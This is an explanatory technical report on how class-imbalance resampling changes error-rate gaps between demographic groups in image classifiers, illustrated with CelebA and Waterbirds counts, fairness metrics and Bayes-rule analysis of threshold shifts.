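# Class-imbalance resampling and performance gaps between demographic groups in image classifiers

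## Class imbalance, demographic groups and the measures of a gap

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as blond or not blond, or pneumonia or no pneumonia. Developers train it on labelled examples, and in many datasets one of the labels is rare, a problem called class imbalance. A common remedy is to resample the training data so that the rare class carries as much weight as the common one. Resampling by class uses only these labels and ignores who is in the pictures. Classifiers often make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, whether grouped by sex, race, age or skin tone, and changing the weight of each class can unintentionally widen or narrow these gaps.

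CelebA is a widely used test case. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes it as a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces from the internet, with 40 labels assigned by paid annotators. The task is to recognise blond hair, which is uncommon in the collection. Fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard network on this task. It labelled 94.8% of the test images correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the combination of hair colour and sex where it was least accurate.

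Suppose the developer now gives the blond images the same total weight as all the others, and the new classifier recognises more of the blond men. The gap between men and women has shrunk for blond hair. But the classifier may also label more dark-haired women as blond, or do worse on older people. Comparing one gap before and after resampling is therefore not enough to show whether resampling served the worse-off group better or moved the disparity somewhere else.

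### From an image to a decision

The network computes a score from the pixels, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that blond hair is more likely. The decision Ŷ is 1 ("blond") when the score R exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, in the notation of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data for each model and each disease (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive decisions that are correct).

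The true-positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of real positives that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags as positive. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

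average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label and n the number of images. Sorting the sum by class shows why a rare class fares badly:

average loss = (n₁/n) L₁ + (n₀/n) L₀

L₁ is the average loss on the n₁ images of blond people and L₀ the average loss on the n₀ others. If 15% of the images show blond people, reducing L₀ lowers the overall loss almost six times as much as an equal reduction in L₁. Training a network that cannot fit every image will therefore favour the common class. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the extreme case of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, where a program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate.

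This arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because modern networks can usually fit every training example. The CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues was 99.9% accurate in training on the combination it classified worst, but only 41.1% accurate on new images. It had memorised the few examples without learning patterns that apply to other photographs. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer memorise the examples, and its accuracy on that combination was 40.4% in training and 37.8% on new images. So a network can fail on rare examples either because it sacrifices accuracy on them to do better on common ones, or because it memorises them. Giving a class extra weight directly counters the first problem. Its effect on memorisation is less clear, since multiplying a loss that is already close to zero changes little.

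*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines three standard ways to balance the classes. Suppose a dataset has 100 blond images and 600 non-blond ones. Subsetting keeps a random 100 of the 600 and discards the rest once, before training starts. Upsampling keeps all 700 but draws each training example by first picking a class with equal probability and then an image within it, so a given blond image comes up six times as often as a given non-blond one. Upweighting doesn't change how images are drawn, but multiplies the loss on every blond image by six.

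Upsampling and upweighting optimize the same objective on average. Subsetting differs from both when the data are finite, because it discards 500 pictures and repeats none. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for what LaBonte and colleagues call upsampling, although the method changes no weight in the loss. Older methods, which *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) reviews, create new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones.

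### Classes, groups and cells

A class is the label that the classifier predicts. A group is a set of people who share a demographic attribute, such as women or patients over 80, whatever their class. One combination of the two, such as blond men, is a cell. With two classes and two groups there are four cells, as in this invented training set of 1,000 photographs:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
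| Blond | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Not blond | 450 | 390 | 840 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Class balancing equalises the row totals. Upweighting does this by multiplying both blond cells by 840/160 = 5.25, so the blond women count as 787.5 images and the blond men as 52.5. The ratio of blond women to blond men stays at 15 to 1. Group balancing equalises the column totals. It multiplies both male cells by 1.5, which does not change the share of blond people among women (25%) or men (2.5%).

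Neither operation weakens the association between hair colour and sex. The odds of being blond are 150 to 450 for women and 10 to 390 for men, so they are 13 times higher for women. This ratio stays at 13 because a constant that multiplies a whole row or column cancels out. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing only the classes, or only the groups, does not make class and group independent.

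Joint balancing does. In the definition of Schrouff and colleagues, each image receives the weight

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

where Y is the class and Z the group. In the table, blond people are 16% of the images and men 40%. Without any association one would expect 6.4% blond men; the actual share is 1%, so every blond man gets a weight of 6.4. Every blond woman gets 0.64. Under these weights 16% of the women and 16% of the men are blond. Blond hair is still rare, however, since the formula leaves the row and column totals where they were. The more drastic and more usual form of joint balancing gives all four cells equal weight, which balances the classes and the groups at the same time.

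Class balancing uses only the class labels that training already needs. Group balancing and joint balancing also require somebody to record the sex, race or age of every person in the training set, which is costly and sometimes not permitted. This is why class balancing attracts interest as a possible remedy for demographic gaps. Because cells are subdivisions of classes, balancing the classes also changes the balance among cells, without any demographic labels, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

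In most of the robustness literature, "group" means what this report calls a cell. For instance, the "group balancing" of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gives equal weight to cells and is a form of joint balancing.

### Measuring a gap at one threshold

Write acc(a) for the share of group a that the classifier labels correctly, and TPR(a) and FPR(a) for the two rates within that group. The accuracy gap between groups a and b is

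accuracy gap = |acc(a) − acc(b)|

It is the most obvious measure and it can be badly misleading. Consider an invented test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Blond, found | Blond, missed | Not blond, wrongly flagged | Not blond, correct | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 480 | 20 | 180 | 320 | 80% | 96% | 36% |
| Men | 120 − 40 = 80 | 120 | 80 | 720 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

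The accuracy gap is zero. Yet the classifier finds 480 of the 500 blond women and only 80 of the 200 blond men, and it wrongly flags 180 of 500 non-blond women against 80 of 800 non-blond men. Accuracy conceals this because it mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the group:

acc(a) = π(a) TPR(a) + (1 − π(a)) (1 − FPR(a))

where π(a) is the share of group a that is really positive. Few of the men are blond, so their low TPR hardly counts. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* accordingly separates accuracy, which depends on how common the condition is, from measures that do not.

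The remedy is to compare the rates one at a time:

TPR gap = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|

FPR gap = |FPR(a) − FPR(b)|

In the example, the two gaps are 56 and 26 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues call a TPR gap of zero equal opportunity. They had in mind outcomes that people want, such as a loan, where everyone who would repay should have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. Equal opportunity does not restrict false positives, so a classifier that labels everybody blond satisfies it. The FPR gap does not measure false negatives, and it is zero for a classifier that labels nobody blond.

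The meaning of a gap also depends on which class counts as positive. If the label is "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so an FPR gap is a difference between groups in how often the model misses disease. This is why *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* can call the FPR gap the "underdiagnosis gap".

Equalized odds, also due to Hardt and colleagues, requires both gaps to be zero. To express a violation as one number, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, add them:

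equalized-odds gap = TPR gap + FPR gap

The example scores 82 points. The sum doesn't show which error is responsible or how well the classifier performs. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a random or constant classifier satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

TPR and FPR are also each computed from fewer images than accuracy is. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, enumerated all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 predictions among the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives of two groups. They also trained six kinds of classifier on income data with varying shares of positives. The TPR gap became unstable when positives were few, and the FPR gap when negatives were few. The accuracy gap was more stable, but that helps little if it stays at zero in a case like the one above. In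 that example, the men's TPR of 40% is based on 200 blond men and is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. With 20 blond men, it would be uncertain by about 21 points.

A gap above zero, by any of these measures, does not prove that training went wrong. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor generally has unequal TPRs and FPRs when the groups differ in their data. Equal rates are guaranteed in one simple case, when the groups differ only in how common the class is, images within a class look alike across groups, and the model does not receive the group as an input. Photographs of faces hardly meet those conditions. Comparing two classifiers on one fixed test set avoids part of this problem, since the people in the pictures stay the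 same and only the training differs.

### Ranking, calibration and the worst cell

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive receives a higher score than a random negative, and one can compute it within each group:

AUROC(a) = P(R₁ > R₀), with both images drawn from group a

AUROC gap = |AUROC(a) − AUROC(b)|

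Here R₁ is the score of the positive and R₀ that of the negative. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gap can be close to zero while decisions differ a good deal. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest-radiograph models at two hospitals that record race. They found no statistically significant AUROC difference between race groups at either hospital. But at a shared threshold, the FPR differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. If one group's scores are higher overall, the ranking within each group is unaffected, but the same threshold gives each group a different operating point.

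The AUROC within groups also doesn't measure how people from different groups rank against each other. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) illustrates this with a score trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races exchanged, the figure was 81%.

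Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. Among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% should really be positive, and this should hold in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r

where A is the group. The calibration gap is the difference between the left-hand sides for two groups, usually averaged over scores. It is possible to have no gap and a useless classifier. In the invented test above, half of the women and a fifth of the men are blond; giving every woman a score of 0.5 and every man 0.2 is perfectly calibrated in both groups and distinguishes nobody from anybody else of the same sex. Calibration also conflicts with equalized odds. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) restates the known result that the two cannot hold together unless the groups have equal shares of positives or the predictions are perfect. Relaxing equalized odds does not help much: according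 to *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), the conflict persists even if only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) abandons differences altogether. It is the lowest accuracy in any cell, despite the name:

WGA = the minimum of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) over all classes y and groups a

For positives, accuracy in a cell is the TPR, and for negatives it is 1 − FPR. The four cells of the example score 96%, 64%, 40% and 90%, so the WGA is 40%. A constant classifier scores zero, so it is hard to get a good WGA by doing badly everywhere. The measure's weakness is that it reflects only one cell, often the smallest and therefore the noisiest. Zietlow and colleagues recommend a related measure, the accuracy of the worst-off demographic group. In the example that would be 80%, because accuracy is 80% for each sex as a whole, and the low accuracy on blond men would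 again be hidden.

### Three verdicts on a changed gap

Suppose that retraining halves the TPR gap in the example, from 56 points to 28. These are three of the ways in which that could happen, again with invented figures:

| | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Women's FPR | Men's FPR | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96% | 40% | 36% | 10% | 56 | 26 |
| Gap reduction | 96% | 68% | 36% | 10% | 28 | 26 |
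| Gap shift | 98% | 70% | 58% | 16% | 28 | 42 |
| Levelling down | 68% | 40% | 36% | 10% | 28 | 26 |

A gap reduction requires that the worse-off group improves and that no comparable new gap opens elsewhere. In a gap shift, one gap shrinks while another grows, in a different error type, group or attribute. Here the classifier labels images "blond" more readily, which helps blond men but mislabels many more dark-haired women. In levelling down, the gap shrinks because the better-off group gets worse. Both gaps are the same in the rows for gap reduction and levelling down, so a report of gaps alone cannot distinguish an outcome that helps blond men from one that helps nobody.

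Mittelstadt and colleagues describe levelling down in an imaginary screening system that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its designers can relabel some doubtful Black patients from low to high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once they judge further false alarms unacceptable, they can still shrink the gap by relabelling white patients from high to low risk. This leaves more white patients untreated without helping any Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the usual practice of reporting only the difference between groups, rather than each group's rate, hides such losses. Zietlow and colleagues found a similar effect on CelebA, where penalising the TPR gap during training lowered accuracy for every group, including the one that was worst off to begin with.

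Real results are often mixtures, and a little arithmetic takes them apart. As long as the same group stays behind,

fall in the gap = gain of the worse-off group + loss of the better-off group

In the table, the TPR gap falls by 28 points in all three cases. The sum is 28 + 0 for the gap reduction, 0 + 28 for levelling down, and 30 − 2 for the gap shift. In the gap shift, TPR rose for both sexes, and the harm appears only in the FPR columns. The sum must therefore be calculated for both error types, which requires every group's TPR and FPR before and after resampling.

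Whether a new gap is "comparable" to the old one is partly a matter of judgement, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan are not equally bad. With several groups, researchers commonly report the best group's result minus the worst's, but Lotfinia and colleagues note that chance makes this difference greater than zero even when all groups perform equally, because each figure comes from a finite number of patients. Searching for gaps that have moved to other groups or attributes requires more comparisons, which produce more false alarms. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* addresses this by testing each subgroup against everyone outside it and using a stricter significance threshold as the number of tests grows.

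## What class balancing does to the demographic mix of the training data

Because class balancing rescales a whole class at once, a demographic group that is common in the rare class gains weight along with it. CelebA shows how large this side effect can be, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues list how many of its training images fall in each cell:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
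| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Their paper also gives the share of blond people among women (24.2%), among men (2.0%) and overall (14.9%). The remaining CelebA calculations are arithmetic on these counts and involve no trained classifier.

### Equal classes, less equal sexes

To bring the blond images from 14.9% of the total weight to 50%, class balancing multiplies the weight of each one by 3.35, and that of every other image by 0.59. Women make up 94.3% of the blond images and 51.7% of the rest. Once both classes have equal weight, the female share of the whole is the plain average of the two:

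(94.3% + 51.7%) / 2 = 73.0%

Balancing the hair-colour classes raises women's share of the data from 58.1% to 73.0% and lowers men's from 41.9% to 27.0%, which makes the imbalance between the sexes considerably worse.

Class balancing raises the share of blond men, the group that has the worst results under ordinary training, from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data. The share of blond women grows by the same factor, so they still outnumber blond men 16.5 to 1. Men's overall share falls entirely because non-blond men drop from 41.1% of the data to 24.1%.

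Class balancing also makes hair colour easier to predict from sex. In the reweighted data, 64.6% of women and 10.6% of men are blond, a difference of 54 percentage points, up from 22 in the original data. A classifier that could detect only a person's sex would do best on the original data by always answering "not blond", which is right for 85.1% of the images. On the class-balanced data, a constant answer is right only half the time, while answering "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is right 71.3% of the time. Using sex therefore adds 21 points of accuracy after balancing and none before, although a real network also sees the hair and may have little need for this shortcut.

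### Has the association become stronger?

By the most familiar measure, it has. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables, called the phi coefficient, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

where a and b are the blond women and men, and c and d the non-blond women and men. Class balancing raises it from 0.31 to 0.48.

Part of the increase in the correlation (phi) comes from the change in totals alone. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, show that phi generally cannot reach 1 when the totals are unequal, however close the association. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died, but phi is only 0.23. In CelebA's original data, phi would be no more than 0.36 even if every blond person were a woman. Class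 balancing raises that maximum to 0.61.

Pohle and colleagues prefer measures that reach 1 under perfect dependence. One is Cole's coefficient, which for a positive association is phi divided by its maximum. It is 0.83 in the smallpox data, and in CelebA class balancing lowers it from 0.86 to 0.79. A third measure, the odds ratio, does not change. Whether class balancing strengthens the association therefore depends on the measure, although it does make sex a better predictor of the label, as the 54-point difference shows.

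### Why rescaling cannot remove it

The odds ratio is the figure that came to 13 in the invented table of 1,000 photographs, the women's odds of being blond divided by the men's. In CelebA it is

ad / bc = (22,880 × 66,874) / (1,387 × 71,629) = 15.4

Multiply the blond row by r₁ and the other row by r₀, then the women's column by k₁ and the men's by k₀. The new odds ratio is

(r₁k₁a × r₀k₀d) / (r₁k₀b × r₀k₁c) = ad / bc

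Because every constant cancels, weighting whole classes and whole groups leaves the odds ratio at 15.4, whereas independence would require a ratio of 1. With random subsetting, this result holds on average, since chance shifts the counts slightly.

Conversely, any two tables with the same odds ratio and no empty cells can be turned into each other by rescaling rows and columns. Lin (2026) gives a short proof in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*. Class and group balancing can therefore change everything about a two-by-two table except its odds ratio. Lin credits the statistician Udny Yule with proposing in 1912 to rescale tables to equal totals so that their associations could be compared.

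Group balancing has a similar limit, because it can worsen class imbalance. Giving women and men equal total weight means weighting each image of a man 1.38 times as heavily as each image of a woman. Because few men are blond, this lowers the weighted share of the blond class, which was already rare, from 14.9% to 13.1%.

A developer might try to have it both ways by alternating the two corrections until the classes and the sexes both stand at 50%. Lin gives the table that results, which depends only on the odds ratio ω. The blond women and the non-blond men each receive a share of

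√ω / (2(1 + √ω))

and the other two cells split the remainder equally. For CelebA that is 39.8% in each of the two large cells and 10.2% in each of the small ones. Such a dataset would pass any check that counts blond against non-blond and women against men. Yet 79.7% of its women are blond and 20.3% of its men, a wider difference than class balancing alone produces.

### Weighting each cell separately

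Joint balancing does remove the association. Schrouff and colleagues' formula would give each blond man a weight of 7.3 and each blond woman 0.62. The other version, equal weight for all four cells, compares with the earlier corrections as follows:

| | Original | Classes balanced | Sexes balanced | Both totals balanced | Four cells balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 58.1% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
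| Blond people | 14.9% | 50.0% | 13.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 10.2% | 25.0% |
| Blond rate, women minus men (points) | 22.2 | 54.0 | 22.2 | 59.4 | 0 |
| Correlation (phi) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 1 |

To get the balance in the last column, subsetting has to cut every cell to 1,387 images, the size of the smallest cell, blond men. This keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images (3.4%) and discards 98% of the non-blond women. Class subsetting keeps 48,534 images.

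Upsampling keeps every image but repeats some of them many times. A quarter of all draws must now come from the 1,387 blond men, so each of them is drawn about 29 times as often as under ordinary sampling, while each non-blond woman is drawn 0.57 times as often. The network can memorise these few men because it sees them so often. Under class upsampling, each blond man is drawn only 3.35 times as often as under ordinary sampling.

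### When a group gains or loses share

CelebA's women gained from class balancing because they were concentrated in the rare class. The general rule takes two lines. Let p be the share of the rare class, s₁ the group's share within that class, and s₀ its share within the common class:

share before = p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀

share after = ½ s₁ + ½ s₀

Subtracting the first from the second gives

change = (½ − p)(s₁ − s₀)

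Because p is below one half, a group's share of the training data rises exactly when the group is more common in the rare class than in the common one. For women in CelebA, the share rises by 0.351 × 0.426, or 14.9 points. The mix changes little if either factor is small, which happens when the classes were already nearly equal in size or when the group is about as common in one class as in the other.

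Schrouff and colleagues derive the same difference and use it to ask when class balancing pushes a group's share further from half. This happens whenever the larger of two groups is over-represented in the rare class, as in CelebA. It can also happen to groups that start out equal. In their example a quarter of the data is positive, all of the positives belong to the group, and so do a third of the negatives. The group begins at one half and ends at two thirds. (One passage of the paper prints one third, but the derivation gives two thirds.)

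If the smaller group is over-represented in the rare class, class balancing moves the groups' shares of the data towards each other. The Waterbirds benchmark of bird photographs is an example, with the background, land or water, as the group. Landbirds are the common class, at 3,682 images to 1,113, and 5% of them appear over water, against 95% of the waterbirds. Class balancing raises the share of water backgrounds from 25.9% to 50.0%, although it does not target the background. (The counts are from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, whose table swaps the names of the two classes.) The odds ratio between bird type and background stays at about 359. Class balancing can also overshoot an equal split. If the rare class is a tenth of the data, a group that makes up 90% of that class and 40% of the common one goes from 45% of the data to 65%.

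Class balancing raises the share of every cell (a combination of class and group) in the rare class and lowers the share of every cell in the common class, regardless of how each group's overall share changes. In Waterbirds, this hurts landbirds photographed over water, a small cell in the common class. Class subsetting keeps only about 56 of the 184 in the training set. LaBonte and colleagues drew attention to this case and advise caution with class subsetting whenever the common class contains such a cell. CelebA has none, since its non-blond images are split almost evenly between women and men.

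Earlier warnings about class balancing come mostly from work on tabular data. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) argued that the usual techniques ignore protected attributes and so "damage the protected attribute balance even more". This is true when the larger group dominates the rare class, but not in general, as Waterbirds shows. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) reports that random oversampling of a bank's marketing records added 11,788 positive examples, only 15% of them from the unprivileged group. The paper describes this as a further decline in the representation of unprivileged positives. But these examples belong to the rare class, so their share of the data must have risen. The numerical gap between privileged and unprivileged positives grew, and the unprivileged group's overall share of the data will have fallen if the group made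 up more than 15% of the negatives.

The rule applies to every attribute at once, including unrecorded ones. Suppose 5% of the X-rays in a hospital's collection show a certain disease. Patients over 80 account for 30% of the X-rays with the disease and 10% of those without it, while women account for 40% and 50%. Class balancing then raises the over-80s' share of the data from 11% to 20% and lowers women's share from 49.5% to 45%. A developer who checks only age will miss the drop in women's share.

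### The same mix, different errors

A classifier's errors can't be predicted from tables like the ones above alone. Class subsetting and class upsampling give CelebA the same expected composition, with 73% women and 2.9% blond men. But when LaBonte and colleagues trained networks on both versions for a long time, accuracy in the worst cell collapsed with upsampling and held up much better with subsetting. They suspect that the upsampled network overfits the few blond men, whose images are repeated far more often during training.

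Hill and colleagues also attribute the damage to the course of training rather than to the class mix. They took networks harmed by a poor choice of balancing method and retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score, on class-balanced images held out of the first round of training. On CelebA, this restored accuracy in the worst cell to about the level of the best class-balanced network, so the harmed networks had evidently kept the features needed to classify blond men.

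Schrouff and colleagues give examples in which a classifier trained on jointly balanced data still performs unequally across groups, for instance because the label is correlated with another trait that remains unbalanced.

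## Theory: how a changed training mix moves each group's error rates

We can use Bayes' rule to predict a classifier's errors, which we can't do from counts of training images, in an idealised case where the training data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to learn the true probability of each class for every possible image x. In this case, class balancing has one exactly predictable effect. Any other effect it has on a real network must come from limits in the data or the model.

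### The class ratio and the evidence in the image

Bayes' rule gives the ideal network's odds of "blond" as a product:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)]

The first factor is the class ratio, the number of blond images for every non-blond one. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an image like x is among blond people than among others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

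log-odds(x) = log class ratio + log likelihood ratio(x)

Class balancing makes the class ratio 1 and its logarithm 0. It doesn't change the mix of images within each class, so the likelihood ratio, which depends only on that mix, stays the same. CelebA's class ratio is 24,267 / 138,503 = 0.175, and its natural logarithm is −1.74. Class balancing therefore raises every image's log-odds by 1.74, regardless of the person's demographic group.

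Adding the same constant to every score does not change their order, so each group keeps its ROC curve (TPR against FPR over all thresholds) and therefore its AUROC. The ranking of people across groups, which Kallus and Zhou measured, also stays the same. Balancing changes only the operating point. A score of 0.5 after balancing corresponds to 0.149 before it, the share of blond images in CelebA. The developer could have made the same decisions without retraining by lowering the ordinary network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.149.

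Such a shift can still change a gap drastically. For the imaginary CelebA classifier that detects only a person's sex, class balancing raises both the TPR gap and the FPR gap from zero to 100 percentage points, because the threshold now falls between the scores for women and men.

In the ideal case, balancing cannot improve how a classifier ranks images. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, prove that ordering images by their likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUROC. The same ordering gives the best F1 score and the best average of TPR and 1 − FPR, if the developer chooses the threshold well. When the model can represent this ordering, ordinary training already targets it, so extra weight or synthetic images can help only by reducing the random error of a finite sample.

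### A test for a mere shift

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, train a network on the imbalanced data and then subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's score. With two classes, this amounts to adding

offset = log((1 − p) / p)

to the log-odds, where p is the share of the rare class. In CelebA the offset is 1.74, the amount that class balancing adds.

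Subtracting the offset from a class-balanced network's log-odds should therefore restore the ordinary network's scores. To test this, a developer can train one network normally and one with class balancing, subtract the offset from the second network's log-odds, and compare each group's TPR and FPR at a threshold of 0.5. If the rates match, balancing only moved the threshold, and the developer could have changed the gaps in the same way by moving the ordinary network's threshold. If they differ by more than chance, balancing also changed how the network ranks images. Comparing each group's AUROC between the two networks is simpler and needs no offset, but it can miss a change in ranking because two different ROC curves can have the same area.

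Menon and colleagues warn against correcting for class imbalance both during and after training. In CelebA, correcting twice would raise the log-odds of "blond" by 3.48, so the classifier would label anyone with an uncorrected score above 3% as blond.

The offset is exact only if resampling changes nothing except the class ratio. Random subsetting, upsampling and upweighting meet this condition on average. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating rare-class examples by interpolation, does not. Its new examples differ from real ones, which changes the likelihood ratio. In an experiment with ensembles of decision trees, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the offset left the AUROC of a SMOTE-trained model at 0.863 but did not fix its calibration.

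Evidence from clinical prediction suggests that real models often behave much like the ideal one. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), random undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE did not raise the AUROC of logistic regression models, and they improved the balance between TPR and FPR only as much as changing the threshold did. They also made the models greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome, as the theory predicts. In CelebA, for example, a balanced score of 50% would correspond to a real probability of 14.9%. The review also cites a comparison of 1,566 models built on four health databases, in which random resampling generally did not raise the AUROC either. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) notes that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often raise sensitivity as much as resampling does. These findings come from patient records rather than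 images and cover patients as a whole, so they do not show that every group's ROC curve stays the same.

### Two groups under one threshold

If class balancing only lowers a shared threshold, no group's TPR or FPR can fall, and the gaps between groups change because some groups' rates rise more than others'. In an invented example, the scores for each class within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average 2 and negatives 0 in group A, while positives average 1 and negatives −1 in group B. The classifier separates the classes equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.92 in each, but group B's scores average one point lower in each class.

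With a threshold t, the rates are

TPR(a) = Φ(μ₁(a) − t)

FPR(a) = Φ(μ₀(a) − t)

where μ₁(a) and μ₀(a) are the average scores of the group's positives and negatives, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Threshold | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
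| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The TPR gap falls from 0.38 to 0.24 and group B's TPR more than doubles, which would count as a gap reduction if only missed positives were measured. But the FPR gap rises from 0.06 to 0.24, because group A's negatives are much closer to the threshold than group B's. This is therefore a gap shift, in which the disadvantage moves from group B's positives to group A's negatives. The sum of the two gaps rises from 0.44 to 0.48. Worst-group accuracy more than doubles, from 31% to 69%, although the ranking of the images has not changed.

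These two thresholds are the ones that class balancing would produce in a suitable dataset. Suppose that the two groups are equally common within each class and the classifier does not know who belongs to which. A threshold of 1.5 then gives the highest accuracy when about 17% of the images are positive, and 0.5 does when the classes are equal. Other starting points change the result:

| Positives in the original data | Best threshold before balancing | TPR gap, before and after | FPR gap, before and after |
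|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.5 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.06 → 0.24 |
| 3.7% | 2.5 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.24 |
| 1.5% | 3.0 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.24 |

When the class is very rare, the ordinary classifier misses most positives in both groups, so the TPR gap is small. Balancing greatly raises the TPR in both groups, but it does so more in group A, so the gap grows. The FPR gap grows in all three cases. Separate thresholds would close both gaps in this example. A threshold of 1 for group A and 0 for group B gives each group a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16. A shared threshold can close both gaps only by giving almost everyone the same label.

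### Changing the mix within a class

Balancing methods that use demographic labels can change the likelihood ratio as well as shift the threshold. The positive class is a mixture of the groups' positives, so giving one group more weight within the class changes p(x | Y = 1). Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse this for two groups, A and B, with B the disadvantaged group. The classifier does not receive the group as an input, and its threshold is 0.5. They compare training on the original data with training on a reference distribution that removes one source of imbalance, and measure the TPR gap on the original population in both cases.

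Their first source is prevalence imbalance: positives are more common in group A than in group B. The reference distribution adds positives from group B until the shares are equal. In CelebA, with women as group A, this would mean multiplying the weight of each blond man by the odds ratio, 15.4, and changing nothing else. The log-odds of an image then rise by

log(1 + (ω − 1) q(x))

where ω is the odds ratio and q(x) is the share of group B among the positives that look like x. The rise is zero for images that only blond women resemble and log 15.4 = 2.73 for images that only blond men resemble. Class balancing, by contrast, adds 1.74 to both. The prevalence correction raises scores most where group B's positives are, which no common shift can do.

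Ma, Zhang and Zhang prove a lower bound on the benefit. Under their conditions,

fall in the TPR gap ≥ [κc / (s_A s_B)] × log(1 + (ω − 1)(s_B + κ))

where s_A and s_B are the groups' shares of all positives. The constant κ measures how far group B's share of the positives just below the threshold exceeds s_B. The constant c is the least density of positives there, per unit of log-odds. Because a gap cannot fall by more than its own size, the original gap must be at least this large too.

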